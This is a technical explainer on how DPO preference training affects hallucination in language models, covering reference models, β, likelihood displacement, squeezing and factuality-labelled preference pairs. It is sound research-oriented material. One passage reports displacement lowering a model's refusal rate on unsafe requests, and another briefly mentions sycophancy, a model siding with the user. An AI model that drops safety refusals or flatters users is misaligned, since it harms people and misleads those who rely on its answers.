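The optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero for any β, and a very small probability has nearly the same effect. Suppose the training data hardly mentions Ada Holm, and the reference model names her in one of every million responses, answers "Orr" in 90%, and abstains in 10%. With the same rewards and β = 0.1, the optimal policy abstains in 94% of responses, answers "Orr" in 6%, and names Holm in 0.1%.

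With a still smaller β of 0.04, the optimal policy would give the correct answer, Holm, 73% of the time. But the model would have learned only one name from one label, and nothing about who designed other bridges. From many such pairs, it might learn to produce a confident name. Chen, Yang and colleagues describe this risk for models that take images as input in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. When a stronger model such as GPT writes the preferred descriptions, it includes details that the smaller model can't perceive, and the smaller model learns "to guess rather than to see".

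For unknown facts, the realistic aim is abstention, but the reference model must also abstain often enough for DPO to make abstention common. If it abstains in only one response in 10,000 and otherwise says "Orr", the optimal policy at β = 0.1 abstains 1.5% of the time. If SFT on abstentions, for example, first raises the reference model's rate to 10%, the optimal policy abstains 94% of the time.

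### Choosing the reference model

Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that generated the dataset's responses as their reference model. When that model isn't available, as is often the case with public datasets, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference. This reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the model that produced the data. It also trains the model to produce the desired format before DPO begins.

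A developer can also use a different, stronger model as the reference. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models, one built on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They trained the models on 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4 and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to about 800 instructions with its own. The benchmark corrects for GPT-4's bias towards long responses.

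The Mistral model's best score was 16.3 with itself as the reference. It reached 20.3 with a stronger model from the same family, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, but only 15.4 with the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Tulu 2 did slightly better with the Llama reference than with itself (11.2 against 10.5). With the Mistral reference, its best score was 7.9, below its pre-DPO score of 8.5, and it degenerated when β was 0.1 or lower.

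Liu, Liu and Cohan conclude that a stronger reference helps if it resembles the model in training, but they tested only two models and two references, which is thin evidence for a general rule. Their more informative result is that the best β was 1.0 with a suitable stronger reference, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when each model served as its own reference. This fits the formula, because a higher β keeps the model closer to its reference, which helps when the reference is good but holds the model back when it is weak.

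### Why expert corrections can teach so little

An obvious way to build preference pairs against hallucination is to let the model answer, have an expert or a stronger model correct the answer, and mark the correction as chosen. The correction is off-policy, meaning that the model being trained would have been unlikely to write it. On-policy responses are sampled from that model or one very close to it. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that whether DPO reduces hallucination depends largely on whether the responses are on-policy.

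The argument depends on the weight each pair gets in the gradient. Take β = 0.1, a hallucinated description with a log-probability of −60 and a correction with −200. Suppose a few training steps raise the correction to −150 and leave the hallucinated description unchanged. The correction's implicit reward is now $0.1\times 50=5$, so the pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007 and the pair has little further effect on training. But the hallucinated description is still $e^{90}$ times as likely as the correction, and the model will go on producing it.

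The paper also makes a stronger claim, that DPO can never learn a response whose reference probability is close to zero because the KL divergence would become infinite. That is true only when the probability is exactly zero. Any long text has a tiny probability, even one the model wrote itself, so it is more useful to compare the probabilities of different responses. The gap in log probability grows with the number of tokens that differ. If a stronger model rewrites a 2,000-token chain of thought, and the log probability of each token is on average 0.5 lower than in the original, the total is 1,000 lower. At β = 0.1, even the optimal policy would give the rewrite a higher probability than the original only if its reward were more than 100 higher. If only a 20-token sentence is rewritten, the gap is 10, and the reward needs to be only more than 1 higher.

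### OPA-DPO

The remedy that Yang, Luo and colleagues propose, On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), changes the reference model before DPO begins. It has four steps:

1. The model describes images or answers questions about them.
2. GPT-4V, a model that can read images, marks the hallucinated sentences and corrects them with as few changes as possible.
3. SFT trains the model on these corrections and on the dataset's own reference answers.
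4. DPO starts from the resulting model, which also serves as the new reference. The corrections and the dataset's answers are the chosen responses, and the model's original outputs are the rejected ones.

After the third step, the corrections are text the model might write itself. The DPO loss in the fourth step has two extra terms. One trains the model to assign a correct description a higher probability when it is given the intact image than when 30% of the pixels are masked, and the other penalises a fall in the probability of the chosen response.

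The team used 4,800 training examples to test the method on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that describes images without writing a long chain of thought. The table gives the percentage of responses that contain a hallucination on two sets of image-description tasks, AMBER and Object HalBench. Coverage is the percentage of the objects in AMBER's images that the descriptions mention.

| Model | Training | AMBER hallucination | Object HalBench hallucination | AMBER coverage |
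|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 34.7 | 55.7 | 51.6 |
| 7B | SFT step only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 52.8 |
| 7B | DPO without the SFT step | 22.6 | 23.0 | 48.0 |
| 7B | Both (OPA-DPO) | 11.6 | 13.0 | 47.9 |
| 13B | None | 31.8 | 51.0 | 51.9 |
| 13B | SFT step only | 21.4 | 31.3 | 54.1 |
| 13B | DPO without the SFT step | 27.5 | 32.7 | 50.4 |
| 13B | Both (OPA-DPO) | 12.8 | 16.3 | 48.3 |

Adding the SFT step to DPO roughly halves the hallucination rates, but it also adds two epochs of training on correct answers, which helps even without DPO. The result supports the on-policy explanation only if the two stages together lower the rates by more than their separate proportional cuts would. If those cuts simply multiplied, the AMBER rates would be about 15% for the smaller model and 19% for the larger. The actual rates are lower, at 11.6% and 12.8%, so the SFT step seems to make DPO more effective.

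The probabilities show a similar pattern. On 200 heavily corrected responses, ordinary DPO left the corrections about as unlikely as before, while OPA-DPO made them much more likely. In the 7B model, ordinary DPO moved the next-token distributions by an average KL divergence of 0.039 from the starting model. In OPA-DPO, the SFT step moved them by 0.276, and the DPO stage then moved them by 0.025 from its own starting point. SFT therefore made most of the change that ordinary DPO failed to make, and DPO worked on the remaining differences.

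The supplement to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) repeats the test on a newer model, LLaVA-OneVision, with 2,400 examples. Before this training, the 7B version hallucinated in 73.3% of its AMBER descriptions. Ordinary DPO reduced this to 68.3%, the SFT step alone to 32.7%, and both together to 25.0%, so SFT accounted for most of the drop. Coverage also fell from 72.9% to 61.2%, so part of the gain came from describing less. The supplement also gives examples of questions with a false premise, such as a request to describe a girl's outfit in a picture of a basketball. The model generally still gave absurd replies after ordinary DPO, but pointed out the mistake after both stages.

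### Sampling both responses from the model

A more direct way to stay on-policy is to sample several responses from the model and compare them. An earlier method of this kind, RLAIF-V, used 16,000 examples on the same 7B model. In the OPA-DPO team's comparison, the model trained with RLAIF-V hallucinated more than the one trained with OPA-DPO on AMBER (16.2% against 11.6%) but less on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images (38% against 45%). With RLAIF-V, the better of two responses can still contain hallucinations, which DPO then reinforces.

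Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, deal with this by training a classifier to judge whether a response contains any hallucination. For each question they sample five responses, choose the one that looks cleanest and reject the one that looks worst. If all five are clean or all five hallucinate, they drop the question, so the model doesn't train on questions for which it never finds a correct answer. Filtering worked better than keeping all the questions, which nearly doubled the training data but raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 34% to 65%, slightly above the untrained model's 61%.

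Their comparison of on-policy and off-policy data is better controlled than the OPA-DPO one, because both versions use the standard DPO loss and the same rejected responses. They differ only in the chosen response, which is the model's own clean answer in the on-policy version and the dataset's answer in the off-policy version.

| Chosen response | Object HalBench hallucination | MMHal-Bench hallucination |
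|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the model | 13.7% | 34% |
| Taken from the dataset | 24.3% | 48% |

Both versions start from a first round of off-policy DPO, which lowered the Object HalBench rate only from 55.0% to 48.7%. The chosen responses may still differ in more than their probability. Yu and colleagues mention that the off-policy round made the model's responses considerably longer, and a longer description gives the model more chances to mention an object that isn't there.

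The paper's theory is weaker than its experiment. It offers a proof that after off-policy training, the most likely hallucinated token remains more likely than the correct ones. But the proof excludes the token in the training example, which is the correct token most likely to overtake the hallucinated one. It also models training as SFT on a single token, with no rejected response to make the hallucination less likely. The proof establishes only that if the training example contains "two", the update doesn't help an equally correct "2" overtake a wrong number.

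### Experiments that vary β

Liu, Liu and Cohan also ran the most direct test of β, using each model as its own reference. These are the AlpacaEval 2 scores:

| β | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate |

The best values of β are five to ten times smaller than the usual 0.1 and close to the point where training breaks down. With about 800 instructions, these scores have a sampling error of roughly one point, so the exact peak is uncertain, but the collapse of Tulu 2 is too large to be sampling error. The token probabilities suggest a reason for the collapse. A smaller β makes the changes to a few tokens more extreme, because the KL penalty applies to whole responses and doesn't prevent a large shift in a single token. Among common tokens, the end-of-response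 marker lost the most probability, so a smaller β generally led to longer outputs.

The best β also depends on the preference pairs. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, in which the two responses are often close in quality. With β at 0.1, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's chosen one 42% of the time. This fell to 33% when they raised β to 0.5. They then replaced the rejected responses with the output of a small SFT model, which made the two responses in each pair easy to tell apart. With these pairs, a larger β tended to help, which they attributed to less overfitting.

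Their method adjusts β for each batch of training pairs:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\big[1+\alpha(\bar M-M_0)\big]\,\beta_0.$$

Here $\bar M$ is the batch's average margin between implicit rewards, $M_0$ is a running average of that margin over earlier batches, $\alpha$ sets how much β changes with the difference between the two, and $\beta_0$ is usually 0.1. Batches of easy pairs get a larger β and so a more cautious update. The method also leaves out pairs with unusual margins. On the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, the win rate rose from 51.5% to 57.1%. Setting β separately for each pair worked much worse. In a mixture with 40% easy pairs, this cut the win rate from 29% to 17%, while setting β per batch raised it to 35%.

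A response with one corrected sentence is close to the original, so these results might favor a small β for such corrections. That is only a guess, because "close" here means similar in overall quality, as judged by people and GPT-4, and a correction that barely changes the wording can make a false answer true.

### Training without a reference model

Some methods drop the reference model altogether. The best known is SimPO, which Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen introduced in *SimPO* (2024). *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out its loss, which for one pair is

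$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w-a_l)-\gamma\big).$$

Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and the rejected response. The margin $\gamma$ sets how far the chosen response should be ahead of the rejected one. β only scales the difference between the two averages and no longer controls the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Its values aren't comparable with DPO's. *SimPO*, for example, reports that a β of 10 works better in some settings.

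This loss treats unlikely corrections differently. Suppose the two descriptions with log-probabilities of −60 and −200 have 100 tokens each. After the correction has risen to −150, it averages −1.5 per token, against −0.6 for the hallucination. With β = 10, the scaled difference is −9, so the pair keeps almost its full weight until the correction is more likely than the hallucination. In principle this solves the problem that OPA-DPO addresses with SFT, but it would also push the model harder towards details that it can't see or doesn't know.

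Whether reference-free training beats DPO overall depends on how well DPO is tuned. *MDPO* (2025), which adapts the reference-free method SimPO to mathematical reasoning, describes SimPO as significantly better than DPO. In tests by Wu and colleagues, SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 28.5 to 21.0 with a Mistral model and by 44.4 to 40.4 with a Llama 3 model. But Liu, Liu and Cohan found that another reference-free method, ORPO, had beaten DPO only because the DPO model used β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, DPO scored 16.3 and ORPO 14.7.

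They also removed the reference model from DPO and changed nothing else. The best score fell to 12.8, and the average response doubled in length. Reference-free methods therefore need another constraint. SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its length. The older methods SLiC-HF and RRHF, described in Liu and colleagues' survey, add an SFT term that keeps good responses likely.

None of these comparisons measured hallucination. Both studies that varied β used GPT-4 to judge responses, and GPT-4 can prefer a confident false answer. The OPA-DPO experiments measured hallucination but kept β at 0.1, and the tuning runs in the supplement varied only the proportion of masked pixels and the weight of the image term. *Forward versus Backward* (Nikazad and Ramanujan, 2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, also set β to 0.1 and reported no other value. The smaller values that did best on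 AlpacaEval 2 may not improve factual accuracy, since they also made responses longer, and longer responses have more room for false claims.

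## Why can the loss fall without the better answer becoming more likely?

In the worked pair above, the trained policy (policy A in this table) made the chosen response more likely. Policy B makes both responses less likely but reaches exactly the same loss, again with β = 0.1:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | −39 | −41 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
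| Policy B | −43 | −45 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

Under policy B, the chosen response is about twenty times ($e^3$) less likely than under the reference model. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so subtracting the same amount from both log-probabilities doesn't change the loss. A developer who watches only the loss or the margin can't tell the two policies apart.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep lowering the loss however the chosen response's probability changes, as long as the rejected response's probability goes to zero. The loss also uses the logarithms of these probabilities, which makes it more sensitive to changes in small ones. If the chosen response has a probability of 10% and the rejected one 1%, a small decrease in the rejected response's probability lowers the loss ten times as much as an equal increase in the chosen one's.

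*MaPPO* (2025) summarizes an argument, from a later paper by Rafailov and colleagues, that the chosen response has to lose probability. Suppose the chosen responses are typical samples from the reference model, as they roughly are after SFT on those same responses. The average change in their log-probability is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0,$$

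so any change to the model lowers it. But this is an average over fresh samples, and training can still raise the particular responses in its dataset. The fall is common, but the argument doesn't make it inevitable.

How much a fall in the better answer's log-probability matters depends partly on which tokens lose probability. In a 2,000-token chain of thought, a drop of 3 spread evenly over the tokens would be imperceptible. If the whole drop falls on the name "Holm", the model becomes twenty times less likely to name the right designer at that point.

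### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it "likelihood displacement" when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Since probabilities sum to 1, other responses must gain the probability that the chosen ones lose. The displacement is benign if that probability goes to equally good responses, such as "Holm designed it" in place of "The designer was Ada Holm", and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as "James Orr".

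Their simplest experiment used prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees, with a one-token answer. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt, repeating this for ten prompts. When they trained the small open model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became notably more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes".

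This design rules out two earlier explanations, that displacement comes from conflicts between training examples or from responses with many tokens. Razin and colleagues attribute displacement to how a model scores tokens. The network turns the prompt into a vector, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector. A token's score is the inner product of the two, and a higher score means a higher probability. A DPO step moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, which also raises the score of any other token whose vector points that way.

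An invented example with one-number vectors shows how "Yes" can win. Let "Yes" be 1, "No" −1 and "Never" −2. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the prompt's number by a multiple of $-1-(-2)=+1$, which is towards "Yes". A step of size 1 changes the three scores by 1, −1 and −2. If the model starts at 10% "Yes", 60% "No" and 30% "Never", it ends at 51%, 41% and 8%. "No" was twice as likely as "Never" and is now 5.4 times as likely, so the loss has fallen, but the most likely answer is "Yes". (The example leaves out changes to the token vectors themselves, which help the chosen token.)

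Razin and colleagues prove how these directions affect the chosen response under simplifying assumptions: very small steps, a single training pair, and prompt vectors that training can adjust freely. For longer responses, they derive a similarity measure called the CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) score,

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the vectors that the model computes before each token of the chosen and the rejected response. A higher score should mean more displacement. To test this, they trained models separately on five groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. The ranking by score matched the ranking by displacement exactly, and in the low-scoring groups the chosen responses became more likely.

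In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Pairs that reject a long, rambling chain of thought in favor of a short one might therefore be especially prone to displacement, but the study didn't include reasoning models.

Displacement can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests even when it is trained to refuse them. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, marked refusals as better than compliance, and trained the model on these pairs. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals and a reward model chose the better one, so most of the training penalized one refusal in favor of another. The model generated both responses itself, so using on-policy data doesn't prevent displacement.

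Pairs in which both answers are abstentions could fail in the same way. If "The plaque doesn't name a designer" is the preferred answer and "I don't know" is the rejected one, the lost probability might go to a hallucinated name such as "James Orr". This is an analogy, since the study measured refusals, not hallucinations.

### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) attribute the falling probabilities to training against the rejected response. To make a token less likely, a gradient step lowers its score and raises the score of every other token in proportion to its own current probability. The most likely token therefore gains the most, while nearly all the others become less likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

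Suppose the next token is "Orr" with a probability of 70%, "Holm" with 20%, a third name with 9%, and the rejected name with 1%. One large step against the rejected name (a step size of 2, applied directly to the scores) changes these to 87%, 9%, 3% and 0.04%. "Orr" gains 17 percentage points, but only about one comes from the rejected name. The rest come from the other two names, which no label had marked as worse. The push towards the chosen token cancels this side effect if both responses share all the text before this token, but not after they diverge.

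Squeezing is strongest when the rejected response is already very unlikely, which is common with off-policy pairs. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images as input, also traces squeezing to "easy" rejected responses. The DPO loss for these responses is already small, but the gradient doesn't shrink enough.

The squeezing effect would explain why running DPO for too long makes even the chosen responses less likely. Later experiments on small models show this pattern. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that in Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the log-probability of the chosen response rises slowly and then falls, while that of the rejected response falls throughout. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, both log-probabilities can fall while probability concentrates on outputs that were already highly likely. If the model's most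 likely answer is a hallucination that appears in no preference pair, squeezing should make it more frequent, though neither study tested this.

Ren and Sutherland also discuss hallucination, but their account concerns SFT. They suggest that a model may use phrases or facts from its answer to one question when it answers another. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes the experiment behind this idea. Small Pythia and Qwen models learned from 5,000 examples, and for 500 of these the researchers tracked the probability of other responses to the same question. Rephrasings of the training response first became more likely and then less likely, while the response to a different training question kept becoming more likely.

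Training on that response's own question raises its probability directly, and training on similar questions raises it a little more. A model that learns that Ada Holm designed one bridge might therefore name her as the designer of another. Ren calls this explanation hypothetical. The experiment measures the probability of whole mismatched responses, which can rise many times over and still be too low for the model ever to produce one.

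### When the labels are almost certain

The squeezing effect grows with longer training, and training has no stopping point when the labels always prefer the same answer in a pair, because only an infinite reward gap between the two answers fits those labels. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the reference model then no longer constrains training, however large β is, because an infinite gap divided by β is still infinite.

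A small sample of labels can hide disagreement. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labelers will all choose it 51% of the time, and with only one label per pair, the preference always looks certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this problem affects RLHF less because its separate reward model usually underfits the labels, which keeps the rewards finite.

If the labels come from a fact-checking program, the developer wants DPO to drive a false answer's probability to zero. But DPO does harm when it suppresses, just as completely, correct answers that the checker mislabeled and good responses that lost only on style.

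Their alternative is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Write $h$ for the margin before multiplication by β:

$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

IPO trains the model toward a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and narrows the gap if it grows too large. If two answers start at 50% each and the labels always agree, IPO ends with 62% on the preferred answer at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1, while DPO moves toward 100% in both cases. In simulations with three possible answers, DPO gave all the probability, at every β tested, to the answer that won every comparison, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model when β was large. The IPO paper contains no experiments with language models.

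IPO limits the gap between the two responses but doesn't stop the chosen one from becoming less likely. Policies A and B both have $h=4$ and the target is 5, so each has an IPO loss of 1. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO.

### Keeping the chosen response likely

A direct remedy is to add an SFT term that rewards a high probability for the chosen response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use

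$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. If the chosen response in the worked pair has 20 tokens and $\alpha=1$, the term adds 1.95 to policy A's loss and 2.15 to policy B's, so policy A now has the lower loss.

Pang and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 20 or 30 solutions to each problem, each with a chain of thought, and paired solutions that reached the right final answer with ones that didn't. They compared several ways of training on such data. The accuracies, in percent, are for grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge):

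| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| DPO after SFT on chosen solutions | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with the added term, first round | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |

Repeating the procedure with fresh solutions from the updated model brought GSM8K to 81.6% after four rounds. The third and fourth rows also show that a round of SFT beforehand does not replace the added term here, although it helped a lot in the OPA-DPO experiments.

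On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely under ordinary DPO and more likely with the added term, as the displacement account predicts. Displacement can't explain all of the gains, though, because the added term also helped on MATH and ARC-Challenge, where ordinary DPO left the chosen solutions about as likely as before. On MATH, most of the improvement seems to come from imitating correct solutions, because SFT alone reached 16.8%. The pairwise part of the loss matters too. On GSM8K, SFT on the chosen solutions made the rejected ones almost as likely as the chosen ones, while the combined loss made the rejected ones less likely.

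The added term could reinforce hallucinations because it raises the probability of every sentence in a chosen solution, including any ungrounded steps. Pang and colleagues checked only final answers, and a random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so some chosen solutions may contain such steps. The term is also ordinary SFT, so it could encourage the borrowed answers that Ren and Sutherland describe.

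DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Smaug*, intervenes only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[h-\lambda\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right]\right).$$

With the penalty weight λ set to 5, policy A's loss stays at 0.51 while policy B's rises to 1.39. The penalty raises the loss when the preferred response becomes less likely, but a large enough drop in the rejected response's log-probability can offset it. If that drop were 100 instead of 7, policy B's loss would be close to zero again.

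Pal and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results among open models with this loss. They attributed the falling probabilities to pairs that differ in only a few words. Razin and colleagues tested that explanation on UltraFeedback and found that the number of edits between two responses didn't predict displacement, but the CHES score did.

Later work provides stronger evidence for the problem than for any one remedy. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero. The added SFT term has some independent support. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), the chosen and rejected log-probabilities at one point in training were −126 and −222 with the term, and −166 and −350 without it. The term kept the chosen responses far more likely but roughly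 halved the gap between the two log-probabilities. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) found that DPO with the term reduced sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, more than plain DPO did.

Changing the data can work better than changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. The benefit held when Razin and colleagues kept up to 15% of the pairs and disappeared when they kept more.

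None of these experiments measured hallucination in a reasoning model. Pang and colleagues' study is the closest on reasoning, but it used an ordinary chat model and scored only final answers. The closest work on hallucination is OPA-DPO, which includes a similar penalty, but its paper tested the method only on image tasks and didn't isolate the penalty's effect. It is therefore unknown whether displacement causes hallucinations in long chains of thought, or whether any of these remedies would prevent them. Developers can at least log the chosen and rejected probabilities separately and check whether the drops in probability occur on names, dates and other factual tokens.

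## How are preference pairs built to reward factual answers?

DPO labels usually come from general human preferences, but the responses people choose don't necessarily contain fewer hallucinations than the ones they reject. People may prefer a fluent "James Orr designed the bridge" to an honest "The plaque doesn't name a designer". Researchers have therefore tried labeling pairs by factual accuracy. They check claims against a source, measure the model's own confidence, correct false answers, or insert errors into true ones.

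### What ordinary preferences reward

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much factual errors affect people's ratings of responses. One group of crowdworkers gave summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less, so raters could easily score a confident falsehood above an abstention.

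Raters also overlook errors in confident text. Hosking and colleagues told models to respond either authoritatively or cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error judgments with their own on a sample of the responses. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors in general, and more in the authoritative responses. They judged the cautious responses less accurate than ordinary ones, although the researchers found them more accurate.

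Automated raters have similar preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and language-model judges preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. Verbose responses have more room for false claims.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured truthfulness at each stage of preference training. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, first with SFT on the chosen responses and then with either PPO or DPO. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions fell by an average of 25%. Most of the drop came from SFT, which doesn't compare responses, so the result is evidence against the chosen responses more than against DPO.

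Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty when training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. The responses became shorter but more confident, and the model answered fewer TriviaQA questions correctly. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. Balancing DPO pairs only for length might cause the same problem, though the experiment didn't test DPO.

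### Checking claims against Wikipedia

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) replaced human preferences with automatic fact-checking. They had Llama-1-7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 people and scored each biography with FActScore, using Wikipedia as the source. Any two biographies of the same person with different scores formed a preference pair, which gave up to 45 pairs per person. They did the same with six answers to each of 900 medical questions.

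A second version scores claims without a source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, the model answers it 20 times, and the share of the most common answer becomes the claim's score. Suppose Holm designed a bridge, but the model answers "Orr" in 18 of 20 attempts when asked who designed it. The false claim that Orr designed it and the true claim that Holm did would both score 0.9, because the score measures only how consistently the model answers the question. These labels favor responses about subjects on which the model is consistent, whether or not it is right.

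The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B on people and medical conditions that were not in the training data. Claims are averages per response.

| Labels | Biographies: true / false claims | Precision | Medical answers: true / false claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 64% |
| Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 90% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78% |
| Model's confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 85% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70% |

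With Wikipedia labels, the model made more true claims and fewer false ones. Confidence labels also reduced false claims, but they slightly reduced true ones too, perhaps because the model learned to avoid subjects it was unsure about.

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to label the pairs and to grade the results, so they also asked people to check responses from Llama-1-7B. These checks confirmed that accuracy improved, but they also showed that FActScore overstated the gain on medical questions. For biographies, the human estimate of accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, about as much as FActScore's. For medical answers, it rose from 66% to 84%, a gain of 18 points, compared with 27 points by FActScore.

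Later work has extended this approach. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies it to summaries and combines several checkers instead of relying on one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) used VeriScore to label ten responses to each prompt and found that the more factual responses tended to be shorter because they left out false statements. This is the opposite of the usual length bias, and DPO learned to produce much shorter answers.

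### Combining factual and helpful pairs

To make a general assistant useful as well as accurate, *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-70B on two kinds of preference pairs. For the instruction-following pairs, the model judged which of its own responses followed the instruction better. For the factuality pairs, a program that retrieves evidence scored several responses to the same instruction, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected responses. *FLAME* dropped factuality pairs whose responses differed too much in how well they followed the instruction, which left 3,315.

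One study built factuality pairs only for instructions that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and not for instructions such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. When it built factuality pairs for every instruction, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

The table shows the averages per biography for 183 people, along with the AlpacaEval win rate against the model in the second row.

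| Training | True claims | False claims | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| SFT, then DPO on ordinary pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on factuality pairs | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| SFT, then DPO on both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Factuality-aware SFT, then DPO on both | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

Ordinary DPO added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones per biography. Factuality pairs alone reversed this but made the model considerably less helpful. The full FLAME method, in the last row, preserved helpfulness and made more true claims than any other version. It still made slightly more false claims than the SFT model, so its better precision comes from adding true claims. Unlike standard SFT, FLAME's SFT stage trains on the model's own responses to factual instructions instead of human-written ones, which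 may contain facts the model doesn't know.

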